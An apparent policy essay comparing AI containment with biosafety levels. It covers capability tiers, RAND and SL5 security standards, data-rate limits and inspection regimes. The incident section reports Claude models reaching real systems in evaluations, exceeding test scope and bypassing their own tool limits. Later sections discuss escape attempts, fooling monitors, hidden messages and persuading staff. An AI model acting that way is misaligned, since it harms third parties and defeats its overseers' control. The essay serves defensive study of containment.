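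A licensing authority would want a tier boundary that two competent assessors could apply with the same result. One of Anthropic's own thresholds, whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, no longer seems to meet that standard. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

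### Perplexity as a yardstick

One response is to replace many tests of ability with a single number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their perplexity figures and use them in shared safety standards, and he published some of OpenAI's.

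A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

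According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed at the end of November 2026 that AI developers agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits would work much like tiers, and OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure for them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one measure among several.

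However, a limit on perplexity would leave a large gap, because OpenAI's proposal measures the base model before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A developer at the limit could keep making its agents more capable through reinforcement learning without changing the measured perplexity, and the limit might even push developers to do more of this training.

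To compare perplexity between their models, companies would have to use the same text and adjust for token length. If one company's tokens are twice as long as another's, equally good predictions produce a perplexity of 16 instead of 4. Two models with the same perplexity might also differ in how much they know about viruses, if one developer had removed virology papers from its training data.

Perplexity would be a poor basis for assigning tiers because a model has the same perplexity in storage as it does when running as an agent with access to a bank account. It could still help developers decide when to run fuller tests, because it takes little compute to calculate and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam score. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly gave cross-entropy loss as an example of a way to track the growth in capability that would prompt new tests.

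### Starting unknown models in a high tier

If testers can't be sure what a model can do, a facility could treat it as dangerous until they know more. Biosafety rules do this for unfamiliar relatives of BSL-4 pathogens. Vaniver proposed a similar rule for AI because Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company keep a new model under ASL-2 security until tests showed that it needed ASL-3. By then it might be too late to secure the model. If news of a pause at that point leaked, thieves could also learn that there was something worth stealing.

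A forum user replied that Anthropic's safety margin already dealt with this problem. Vaniver answered that some model would still be the first to cross the line, and that it would be safer if this happened in a facility that already had the stronger safeguards. He asked what a developer should do if its researchers saw a 10% chance that the next round of training would produce an ASL-3 model. The margin doesn't cover this case. Under a high starting tier, the developer would have to build the safeguards before beginning the training. Anthropic's later rule on the burden of proof only partly solves the problem, because it applies once testing is under way rather than before training.

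A high default also removes a developer's incentive to keep quiet about a model's abilities, because the model stays in the high tier until someone shows that it belongs lower. The developer might still run weak tests and present the results as reassuring, so someone else would have to judge them.

A strict rule would treat every new AI model as unknown and send it to the most secure facilities. This would happen often, because AI developers release new models every few months, whereas virologists seldom meet a new relative of Ebola. A more practical rule might let a slightly modified model keep the tier of the original and start a model from a much larger training run at the top tier. Even that rule could put a modified model in too low a tier, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards.

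The rule also requires an authority to decide in advance which tests, and how many months of uneventful use, would justify moving a model to a lower tier. There must also be facilities that can meet the top tier's requirements. Vaniver mentions that samples from other planets belong at BSL-4 by default, under rules stricter than any current BSL-4 laboratory could meet. If an authority assigned unknown models to a tier that no existing facility could meet, it would in effect be banning them, and it might prefer to ban them explicitly.

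### Assigning tiers to experiments

A biosafety level is assigned to a specific activity rather than to a pathogen, and an AI containment tier could work the same way. Assessors would consider the model, the tools it can use, its network access and the purpose of the experiment. They would still be unsure about the model's abilities, but the facility controls the tools, access and purpose, and can describe them exactly before the work starts.

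Anthropic has moved in this direction. In 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and began to allow different safeguards for public release, internal use and trusted users. Version 3.4 of its policy lists "capability or usage" thresholds. One applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to carry out serious sabotage. The same model could meet this threshold when used inside an AI company but not when used in a school.

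A model's weights can be stolen even when no experiment is running, so the minimum standard for storing them has to depend on the model, whatever researchers plan to do with it. Network connections also complicate the comparison with pathogen laboratories. Spinning a virus in a centrifuge makes an accident more likely but leaves the containment intact, while connecting an agent to the internet gives it more power and also opens a hole in its containment. For some experiments, adding safeguards may be a poor substitute for removing the connection.

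### A coding agent in a four-tier scheme

The table below is an illustration and not an existing or proposed standard. Any experiment with a model from the first row is in tier 1. Every other experiment goes in the highest tier that its model, tools or purpose reaches.

| AI containment tier | Model | Tools and network | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too weak to cause serious harm, such as a chess program | Any | Any |
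| 2 | Tested, with no sign of dangerous abilities | None, or a command line on an isolated computer | Measuring ordinary performance |
| 3 | Tested, with some dangerous abilities | Approved outside sites, through a monitored connection | Further training that could add abilities |
| 4 | Untested, or able to help cause a catastrophe | Open internet, or control of accounts, money or outside computers | Deliberately bringing out dangerous behaviour |

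Suppose researchers want to measure how well a coding agent fixes bugs in a payroll program. Testers have found no dangerous abilities in its model. The agent works through a command line on an isolated computer that holds a copy of the program, so the experiment is in tier 2.

The agent fails at many of the repairs because it needs software libraries that are not on the computer. The researchers ask for permission to let it download them from two approved sites. This moves the experiment to tier 3, although the model's weights have not changed. A download also sends information out, since the agent has to request a file by name and could hide data in the request. Someone therefore has to monitor both the requests and the files that come back.

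Next, the researchers want to know whether the agent can run the payroll service by itself on rented computers. They propose to give it an account, a budget and open internet access. This puts the experiment in tier 4, because the agent could start programs on machines the facility does not control. Reviewers might refuse, or ask the researchers to build a simulated rental service on the isolated computer. The simulation would bring the experiment back to tier 2, but the results would be less reliable if the agent could tell that the service was not real.

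Removing a tool, such as access to the download sites, should lower the experiment's tier only after staff delete any passwords, programs or notes the agent saved while it had that access. If the researchers replace the model with a new, untested version, the experiment goes straight to tier 4, even on the isolated computer. It can return to tier 2 if tests find nothing worrying.

The scheme ignores how the three features combine, because the highest one alone sets the tier. A model with some dangerous abilities, a monitored connection and further training is in tier 3, the same as an experiment with only one of these. The scheme also leaves out scale, though a thousand copies of an agent working together may be able to do things that one cannot. Anthropic noted in 2023 that the abilities of a large group of models could be hard to predict.

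A facility that used such a table would need a list of changes that require a new assessment, like the Select Agent Program's list for ventilation systems. The list would include new tools, new connections, new model versions, further training and large increases in the number of copies. AI researchers make such changes far more often than laboratories replace ventilation fans. To avoid frequent delays, reviewers could approve a range of tools and model versions at the start, and reassess the experiment only when researchers wanted to go outside that range or testers discovered a new ability in the model.

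## What an AI containment facility would need and how it could be tested

A facility for the most dangerous AI experiments would have to prevent theft, by stopping outsiders and disloyal staff from copying the model's weights, and provide containment, by stopping the running system from affecting the world outside. The equivalents in biology are biosecurity and biosafety, and biologists' rules on accidents are more thorough than their rules on theft. But nearly all the detailed requirements in AI standards concern theft.

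### RAND's five security levels

Several of these standards build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. It grades an AI developer's security by the most capable attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals, and insiders |
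| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

A biosafety level depends on the work in the laboratory, while a security level depends on who might attack. A data centre at SL3 has the same protection whether its models write poetry or design weapons, so someone has to decide separately which models need which level.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* groups the attacks that a developer must prepare for, including those that use software flaws, compromised suppliers, poorly guarded extra copies of sensitive data, and signals that leak from equipment. It also covers attacks on networks with no outside connection, so a facility disconnected from the internet would still need other defenses.

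### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data-centre companies and government specialists, has drafted requirements for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation, with up to $1 billion and access to a state's existing infrastructure. The Task Force wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

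The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so it keeps the original controls and adds guidance to them. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain sensitive actions, but lets each organisation choose which actions. The overlay directs organisations to apply this control especially to operations on dangerous models. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

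Computers that need direct access to the weights sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a larger network that has no outside connections. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there. Each enclave occupies a single site. The larger network can join several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, connected in series. Using different manufacturers guards against a shared fault that defeats both devices at once, as can happen with two similar exhaust filters.

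The building follows US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and staff enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. Shielded racks around the enclave's computers must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of the original power.

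A tester can measure that shielding with a transmitter and a receiver. The draft sets a few other definite pass marks. The encryption devices between sites must be validated at the third of four levels in a federal standard, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the sensitive material.

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to arrange, and some of those are unfinished. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against such an attacker without government help. They also do not know whether AI chips with the necessary protections will be available in time.

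The draft also has no measures specifically for a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its operators do not want. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a system as a kind of insider threat and expect defences against foreign spies to cover much of the danger. This is plausible for shielding, which blocks a radio signal whoever sends it. But they mainly have in mind a company whose models automate AI research, and those models' experiments run in confined environments outside the enclave, where code does not need full human review. The strictest rules therefore protect the weights, but a containment facility would need equally strict rules wherever the model acts.

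### Limiting how fast data can leave

The draft's most interesting barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. If the weights take up *S* bits and the limit is *C* bits per second, copying them out takes at least *S*/*C* seconds, even if nobody notices the theft.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights of eight bits each, so *S* is 8 trillion bits. With a limit of one million bits per second, copying takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. With a limit of one billion bits per second, it takes a little over two hours. A thief who accepted a compressed copy half the size would need half the time.

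The method protects well against the theft of weights because weights are enormous and most useful outputs are small. One million bits is roughly 20,000 words of English, so the slower limit would hardly inconvenience researchers who wanted to read the model's answers. It would do very little to stop dangerous text, because instructions for making a weapon are also short enough to leave in well under a second.

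An inspector could easily measure the rate but would have no threshold to compare it with, because Thiergart and colleagues have not yet proposed one. The threshold would have to depend on the model's size and on how long a stolen copy would stay valuable.

### Other standards in progress

NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data centres in July, where RAND presented an SL3 standard. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) presented a framework for a data-centre security standard. The SL5 Task Force presented its overlay and AI705, a companion for secure rooms.

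NIST has also released a draft, SP 800-239, which analyses threats to AI data centres and recommends safeguards. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft is voluntary and was open for comment until 25 September. It covers only the computing environment, and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. This is like a biosafety manual that covers the safety cabinet but not the room around it. Wiley Rein still expects the final version to have wide effects, because government contracts have often made NIST's voluntary publications compulsory. The BMBL gained some of its force in a similar way, through the select agent inspections.

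In a separate project, NIST is writing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems in general. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and took early comments on an outline until February 2026.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains why the older standards are not enough. An ordinary data centre focuses its defences on traffic entering and leaving, but during training most traffic runs between chips inside the building, often too fast for ordinary monitoring. Long training runs also save checkpoints so they can restart after a fault, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends overlays on existing standards until a dedicated one exists.

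Containment has received less of this attention. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts to list work the field still has to do. This includes writing protocols for auditing AI companies, working out how an AI system might attack the computers that host it, and writing specifications for the most demanding red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Some of the contributors disclose that they work for a company that sells red-teaming and audits, but the gaps in the SL5 draft support their view that this work remains undone.

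### Proposals for containing AI systems

Researchers proposed ways to contain AI long before anyone wrote a facility standard. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, described three grades:

- **Light containment** uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers.
- **Medium containment** accepts moderate costs, such as special hardware or independent supervisors who watch in real time and practise with drills.
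- **Heavy containment** is for systems more intelligent than people, and might restrict their output to a few yes-or-no answers.

Each grade includes the layers of the one before, as biosafety levels do. Babcock and colleagues wanted different kinds of layers, since any one could have an undiscovered flaw. Every major software isolation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They also recommended tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when it does something suspicious. They thought an air gap, meaning physical disconnection from outside networks, was not enough, because a disconnected system might still tamper with its tests or monitors.

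They expected developers in a race to refuse heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. A licensed facility under a general prohibition would face less of that pressure, at least from rivals who obeyed the law. Its researchers would still be tempted to bypass any safeguard that made their work too inconvenient, a risk that Babcock and colleagues also raised.

Samuel Hammond proposed something closer to a national containment facility in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The US government would own highly secure, air-gapped data centres, and three safety tiers modelled on those for biological laboratories would determine which projects had to use them. Companies could continue "green" work freely. For "orange" work, such as models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially and accept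 safety tests and audits. "Red" work could be done only in the government's data centres.

Hammond wanted the government to build models more powerful than companies could yet justify paying for, including some that it had reason to think dangerous, so that it would learn about their abilities years in advance. He did not want to slow AI research down. He acknowledged that his plan might produce a superintelligence, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. His argument depends on those conditions, and his essay specifies little about them beyond high security and the air gap. He also compared red work to gain-of-function research. That comparison has helped his case less since July 2026, when the United States stopped funding the most dangerous research of that kind, regardless of how good the laboratory is.

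### Evaluations that reached the real internet

Several incidents in 2026 showed how containment fails in practice. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the test environments. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also referred to a case at OpenAI, where models used an unknown software flaw to escape an environment that was actually sealed.

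The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of the 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

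Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

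Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that the measure would last until Anthropic could guarantee control of its agents. Disconnection is the simplest barrier, but it prevents researchers from studying how an agent behaves on the real internet.

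Anthropic was slow to detect the break-ins. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and so missed a fourth break-in from January, which Anthropic found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In a BSL-4 laboratory, an alarm should sound as soon as inward airflow is lost. Anthropic could search past activity, though, because it had kept a detailed record, which few laboratories have of their workers' movements.

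The models in the cybersecurity tests ran without some of their usual safeguards, on tasks that rewarded persistence in getting past obstacles. These incidents are therefore a poor guide to everyday use but a better one to a containment facility, where researchers would run this kind of test deliberately.

### A comparison with BSL-4

The table pairs the main elements of a BSL-4 laboratory with possible AI counterparts. The counterparts come from the SL5 draft, Anthropic's recent practices and some obvious extensions of them.

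| Element | BSL-4 | AI counterpart | Measurable pass mark for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Airtight rooms under negative pressure | Air-gapped network in a shielded room; sandboxes (isolated software environments) | Yes for shielding; no for sandboxes |
| Entry and exit | Air-supplied suits; chemical and body showers | Interlocking doors, vetted staff in pairs, screening of incoming data | Partly: doors and alarms, but not vetting or data screening |
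| Outgoing data | Exhaust filters; proven methods of killing samples | Limit on the data rate; review of results | Rate is measurable, but has no agreed limit; none for content |
| Waste and retired hardware | Autoclave; treatment of waste water | Wiping or destruction of drives and other parts that hold data | Yes for each known item; no for forgotten copies |
| Failure tests | Staff stop fans and cut power | Staff disable monitors and cut power; the model tries to escape | Yes for planned faults; no for escape attempts |
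| Re-test triggers | Changes to ventilation, controls or structure | New models, tools, connections or settings | Can be a definite list, but none is agreed |

**Boundary.** Inspectors can measure a physical boundary much as they measure airtightness. A sandbox is harder to judge because its strength depends on flaws that nobody has found yet. Unlike a leak in a wall, which can be measured from the day it appears, a software flaw may let nothing through for years and then let everything through once a system discovers it.

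**Entry and exit.** Researchers bring training data, software and test questions into an AI facility, and any of these could carry an attack. The SL5 draft requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automatic screening, with human review of suspicious items. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker, so passing the screen is weak evidence that data is safe.

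**Waste and retired hardware.** A discarded drive may contain a complete checkpoint. Staff can wipe it, shred it and inspect the fragments, which is simpler than showing that an autoclave has killed every microbe in a load. Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard adds no specific rules for disposal. Keeping a complete inventory would be the hardest part, because staff can forget an extra copy of a model as easily as a vial in a cold room.

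**Failure tests.** The BSL-4 method of making one part fail at a time would also work well for AI containment. Staff could switch off a monitor and check that the agent stops, or cut the power and check that every outside connection stays closed when power returns. They could also run a harmless program that tries to contact an outside address, then check that the boundary blocks it and an alarm sounds. This program would serve the same purpose as the harmless aerosol in a filter test, but it would be a weak surrogate because a simple program is much easier to stop than a capable agent.

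Before an evaluation, Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration, have the model look for weaknesses in it, and then have the model try to escape. They should do this without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and they should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. This is like testing a filter by releasing Ebola virus behind it, which would be reckless without a reliable second barrier.

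A facility can also withstand hundreds of escape attempts in testing and still fail later. Suppose a model escapes once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent. Testers who make 300 attempts have a 74% chance of seeing no escape. If they then run the evaluation 1,000 times, and the model tries equally hard each time, there is a 63% chance of at least one escape. Anthropic recommends testing at length because some evaluations involve thousands of runs.

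**Re-test triggers.** Re-testing after frequent changes would be less of a burden here than in a laboratory, because a program can check a sandbox's settings in seconds, while a ventilation test can interrupt work. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It has also overhauled its reinforcement learning environments. During a freeze of about a month, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, including misconfigurations, and required every repaired one to pass a new review. An automatic check finds only the faults its designers thought of, so it could supplement occasional full tests but not replace them.

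### A system that can reason about its containment

The most serious difference from biosafety is that an AI system may form beliefs about where it is and whether anyone is watching. In the July incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation, but the models then encountered evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic suspects motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets such evidence in a way that lets it keep believing in the simulation. Anthropic found that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked those systems, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

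The models did not try to hide what they had done or coordinate with other agents, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. This looks like recklessness rather than a planned escape. But a system planning an escape could wait for a better opportunity, so good behaviour during an inspection would not be enough to certify a facility.

An inspector can measure the shielding, the data limit and the air gap with the AI system switched off, so the results do not depend on its behavior. Designers should therefore rely on these barriers as far as possible and treat the model's good behavior as extra protection. Even if the barriers were measured perfectly, the facility's staff could still be deceived about the model.

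Babcock and colleagues suggested keeping information about the containment away from the system, since researchers control what it learns from. That was easier to imagine in 2017 than it is now, when leading models learn from vast amounts of public text that may well include the security standards. Keeping a facility's design secret would deny the system some useful information, but would also make it harder for outsiders to judge the design.

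### Copies

Viruses replicate too, but health officials can isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts, and no such remedy exists for copied weights. The AI's one disadvantage compared with a virus is that a large model needs powerful, expensive chips, so most computers could store parts of it but not run it.

Copying also helps testers. They can restart an identical model from the same point thousands of times and change one detail of its situation, as Anthropic did with the edited transcript. Biologists can't rerun a laboratory accident with only one detail changed.

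### People inside the facility

Unlike a pathogen, a confined AI could try to persuade staff to release it by offering them money, sympathy or a clever argument. Babcock and colleagues point to the AI box experiment, an informal role-playing exercise by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The exercise suggested that human weaknesses make containment difficult. The evidence is thin because the players were people in a game, but a future system might well be more persuasive than they were.

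Only a few people need to deal with a contained system directly, so a facility can choose and train them carefully. It can also require two people to approve any change to the boundary, though this helps less if both have read the same persuasive messages from the system. It would be better if the people who could open a connection never talked to the system. Inspectors could check that separation on paper and run drills, but no drill would show how staff would respond to a more persuasive system than anyone had met.

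Staff can also undermine containment without being persuaded to. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore tripwires that seemed to give false alarms. In 2026 Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Results that have to leave

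A facility that released nothing would be safe but useless. BSL-4 scientists can kill the virus in a sample before taking it out, but no comparable treatment makes a model's output harmless while preserving what researchers want to learn from it. A report might contain dangerous instructions or a message that its human reviewers cannot see. The text might also persuade the reviewers themselves.

Researchers can reduce the risk by fixing the form of the results before the experiment begins. Twenty yes-or-no answers can convey one of about a million possible messages, which leaves little room for manipulation. A table of test scores can convey more, and free text more still. But the most valuable findings, such as how a model reasons when it decides to deceive someone, are hard to put into a table. Reviewers might let detailed transcripts circulate inside the facility and release only human-written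 summaries, though outside scientists would find these harder to check.

### The value of partial containment

Babcock and colleagues quote the writer Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. They agree that it is not a permanent solution, but think it could give researchers a chance to test a system and make it safer. An imperfect barrier can still slow an escape and reveal that one is under way. For example, a data limit that makes stealing a model take 93 days gives guards that long to notice. Anthropic now uses an automatic monitor to look for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

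An escape is easier to detect when it takes several steps. If monitors have an independent 50% chance of noticing each step, a system that needs five steps has about a 3% chance of completing them all unnoticed. That independence is doubtful, because a system that had learned what the monitors overlook could use that knowledge at every step. An alarm is also useless unless someone on duty has the authority to stop the experiment and is willing to do so even though the alarm may be false.

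This reply is most convincing for systems whose first attempts to escape are likely to be clumsy, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that such attempts leave plenty of evidence. It is much less convincing for a system more capable than the people guarding it, because nobody has data on how often their monitors would notice its attempts. A licensing authority could accept partial containment for the first kind of system and still refuse to license work on the second.

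## Who could accredit and inspect AI facilities

Tests of an AI containment facility are useful only if somebody can demand the results, understand them and close the facility if it fails. An inspector therefore needs legal power to enter and close the site, technical competence, independence from the people who run it, and access to their confidential information. No organisation currently has all four. The table gives a rough judgement of five candidates.

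| Candidate | Power to enter and close | Competence | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government licensing agency | None until a law creates it | Would have to recruit | Good, if it neither runs nor buys AI systems | Whatever the law grants |
| Accredited private auditors | None of their own | Better on theft than on containment | Weak while the client pays | By contract |
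| Defence-style clearance | Strong for government secrets only | Strong on spies, weak on AI behaviour | Doubtful where the military is a customer | Strong |
| Reviewers chosen by the developer | None | Probably the strongest | Weak | Sometimes deep, but revocable |
| International inspectorate | None until a treaty creates it | Would depend on member states | Good towards companies, disputed between states | Hardest to negotiate |

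### A licensing agency

CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, is the closest American body to a licensing agency for AI. It evaluates models and helps to write standards, but NIST is not a regulator and cannot close a facility. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more power, including the ability to demand access to a general-purpose model and have it withdrawn from the market. However, the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, so it might not cover the facilities licensed under a prohibition.

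A law patterned on the Select Agent Program would make it an offence to hold or run certain AI models without registration, and each registration would name the models, rooms, people and purposes it covered. In the United States, the law would also have to define inspectors' right of entry carefully. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it allowed warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, provided the statute limits their time, place and scope.

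Besides access to the building, inspectors would need accounts on the facility's computers and authority over any machines it rents elsewhere. They would also need a way to suspend work without destroying it. Just as a suspended pathogen laboratory can lock its samples in a freezer, an AI facility could encrypt the model's weights and split the key so that neither the facility nor the agency could restart the model alone. This would work only if no unencrypted copies remained.

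Short inspection visits would work poorly for AI facilities, because their models, tools and settings can change from day to day. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to a better precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which since 1978 has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant to watch daily operations. A resident inspector at an AI facility could check the sandbox before each experiment and attend the meetings where staff decide whether an alarm was false.

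The agency would have to be separate from any department that ran AI facilities or relied on their work, to avoid a conflict of interest like the one at Pirbright. This separation would be difficult if the government owned the most secure data centres, as Samuel Hammond proposed.

Companies will also try to influence the law. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress in 2026, and it leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block an AI system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled it better, but defended its wider record, including its support for California's AI safety law. A licensing agency that had to prove a catastrophe was likely before closing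 a facility would be much weaker than the Select Agent Program, which can stop work when a required filter fails.

### Private auditors accredited by a public body

A government short of experts could have private auditors inspect the facilities. CAISI or a counterpart such as the UK's AI Security Institute would write the standard, and a public body would accredit the auditors. ISO 35001 already has this kind of accreditation chain.

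Part of this chain exists for AI. Companies can obtain certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems. Like ISO 35001, it covers policies and responsibilities, and a certificate does not show that a sandbox would contain an AI system. The draft security standards for data centres would give auditors more to measure, but no comparable standard exists for containment yet.

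Demand for auditors is growing. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has engaged METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wants evaluators who have expertise, including in how tests can mislead, and who are independent, so they cannot hold Anthropic shares or depend on it financially. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them, whereas a public body would do so under an accreditation scheme.

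Accountancy has stricter rules on independence. Gyges (2026) notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Many AI evaluators and developers know each other socially, so a government that applied this rule to AI would probably disqualify a good number of the most capable people.

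A bigger problem is who pays the inspectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

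An AI law could copy this arrangement by charging each facility a levy and letting the regulator assign the auditor. It should also require auditors to report serious faults to the regulator even if the facility objects. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. Emissions from a chimney have a true value that a second auditor can measure, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model was hiding an ability.

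A private auditor cannot close a facility. It can refuse a certificate, but that stops the work only if the law requires the certificate for a licence. Private auditors would therefore reduce the agency's workload but could not replace the agency.

### Defence-style facility clearance

The United States already inspects thousands of private sites that hold government secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this for the Pentagon and many other departments. To apply for clearance, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor it, usually because a contract requires access to classified information. DCSA then checks for foreign ownership or influence, key managers obtain personal clearances, and the company appoints a security officer. DCSA reviews the site from time to time and can withdraw the clearance, which stops the classified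 work but not the company's other business.

This system's advantages over the other candidates are that its inspectors can see secret information and the government investigates the staff. The SL5 Standard expresses doubt that a company could investigate its staff well enough alone.

The US security clearance system is designed to keep information from unauthorized people, and its inspectors aren't specifically trained to judge what an AI system might do. They could check that nobody carries a drive out of the building, but they probably couldn't determine whether an agent could get a message past the output filter. Clearances also generally require US citizenship, which would exclude many AI researchers.

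DCSA's authority also depends on classification. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone produced it for the government. A private company's model weights normally meet none of these conditions. Congress could extend the system with a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret even when a private citizen works it out. A similar rule for dangerous models would give inspectors a clear basis for entry, but it could also make it a crime for researchers to discuss their own results.

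The Pentagon would be a poor sole regulator because it is a major potential customer for the systems. Secrecy would also hide its mistakes, as it did when the CDC declined to explain the suspension at Fort Detrick. Defence clearance would work better as one requirement within a civilian licence, covering theft prevention and staff vetting.

### Reviewers chosen by the developer

Most outside scrutiny of leading AI developers currently comes from organisations that the developers invite in. METR has the longest record of published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had the unredacted report, written answers to their questions and interviews with staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately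 support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR also published an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report, which suggests that a reviewer with no legal power can still get a weak argument rewritten.

The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited. The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion.

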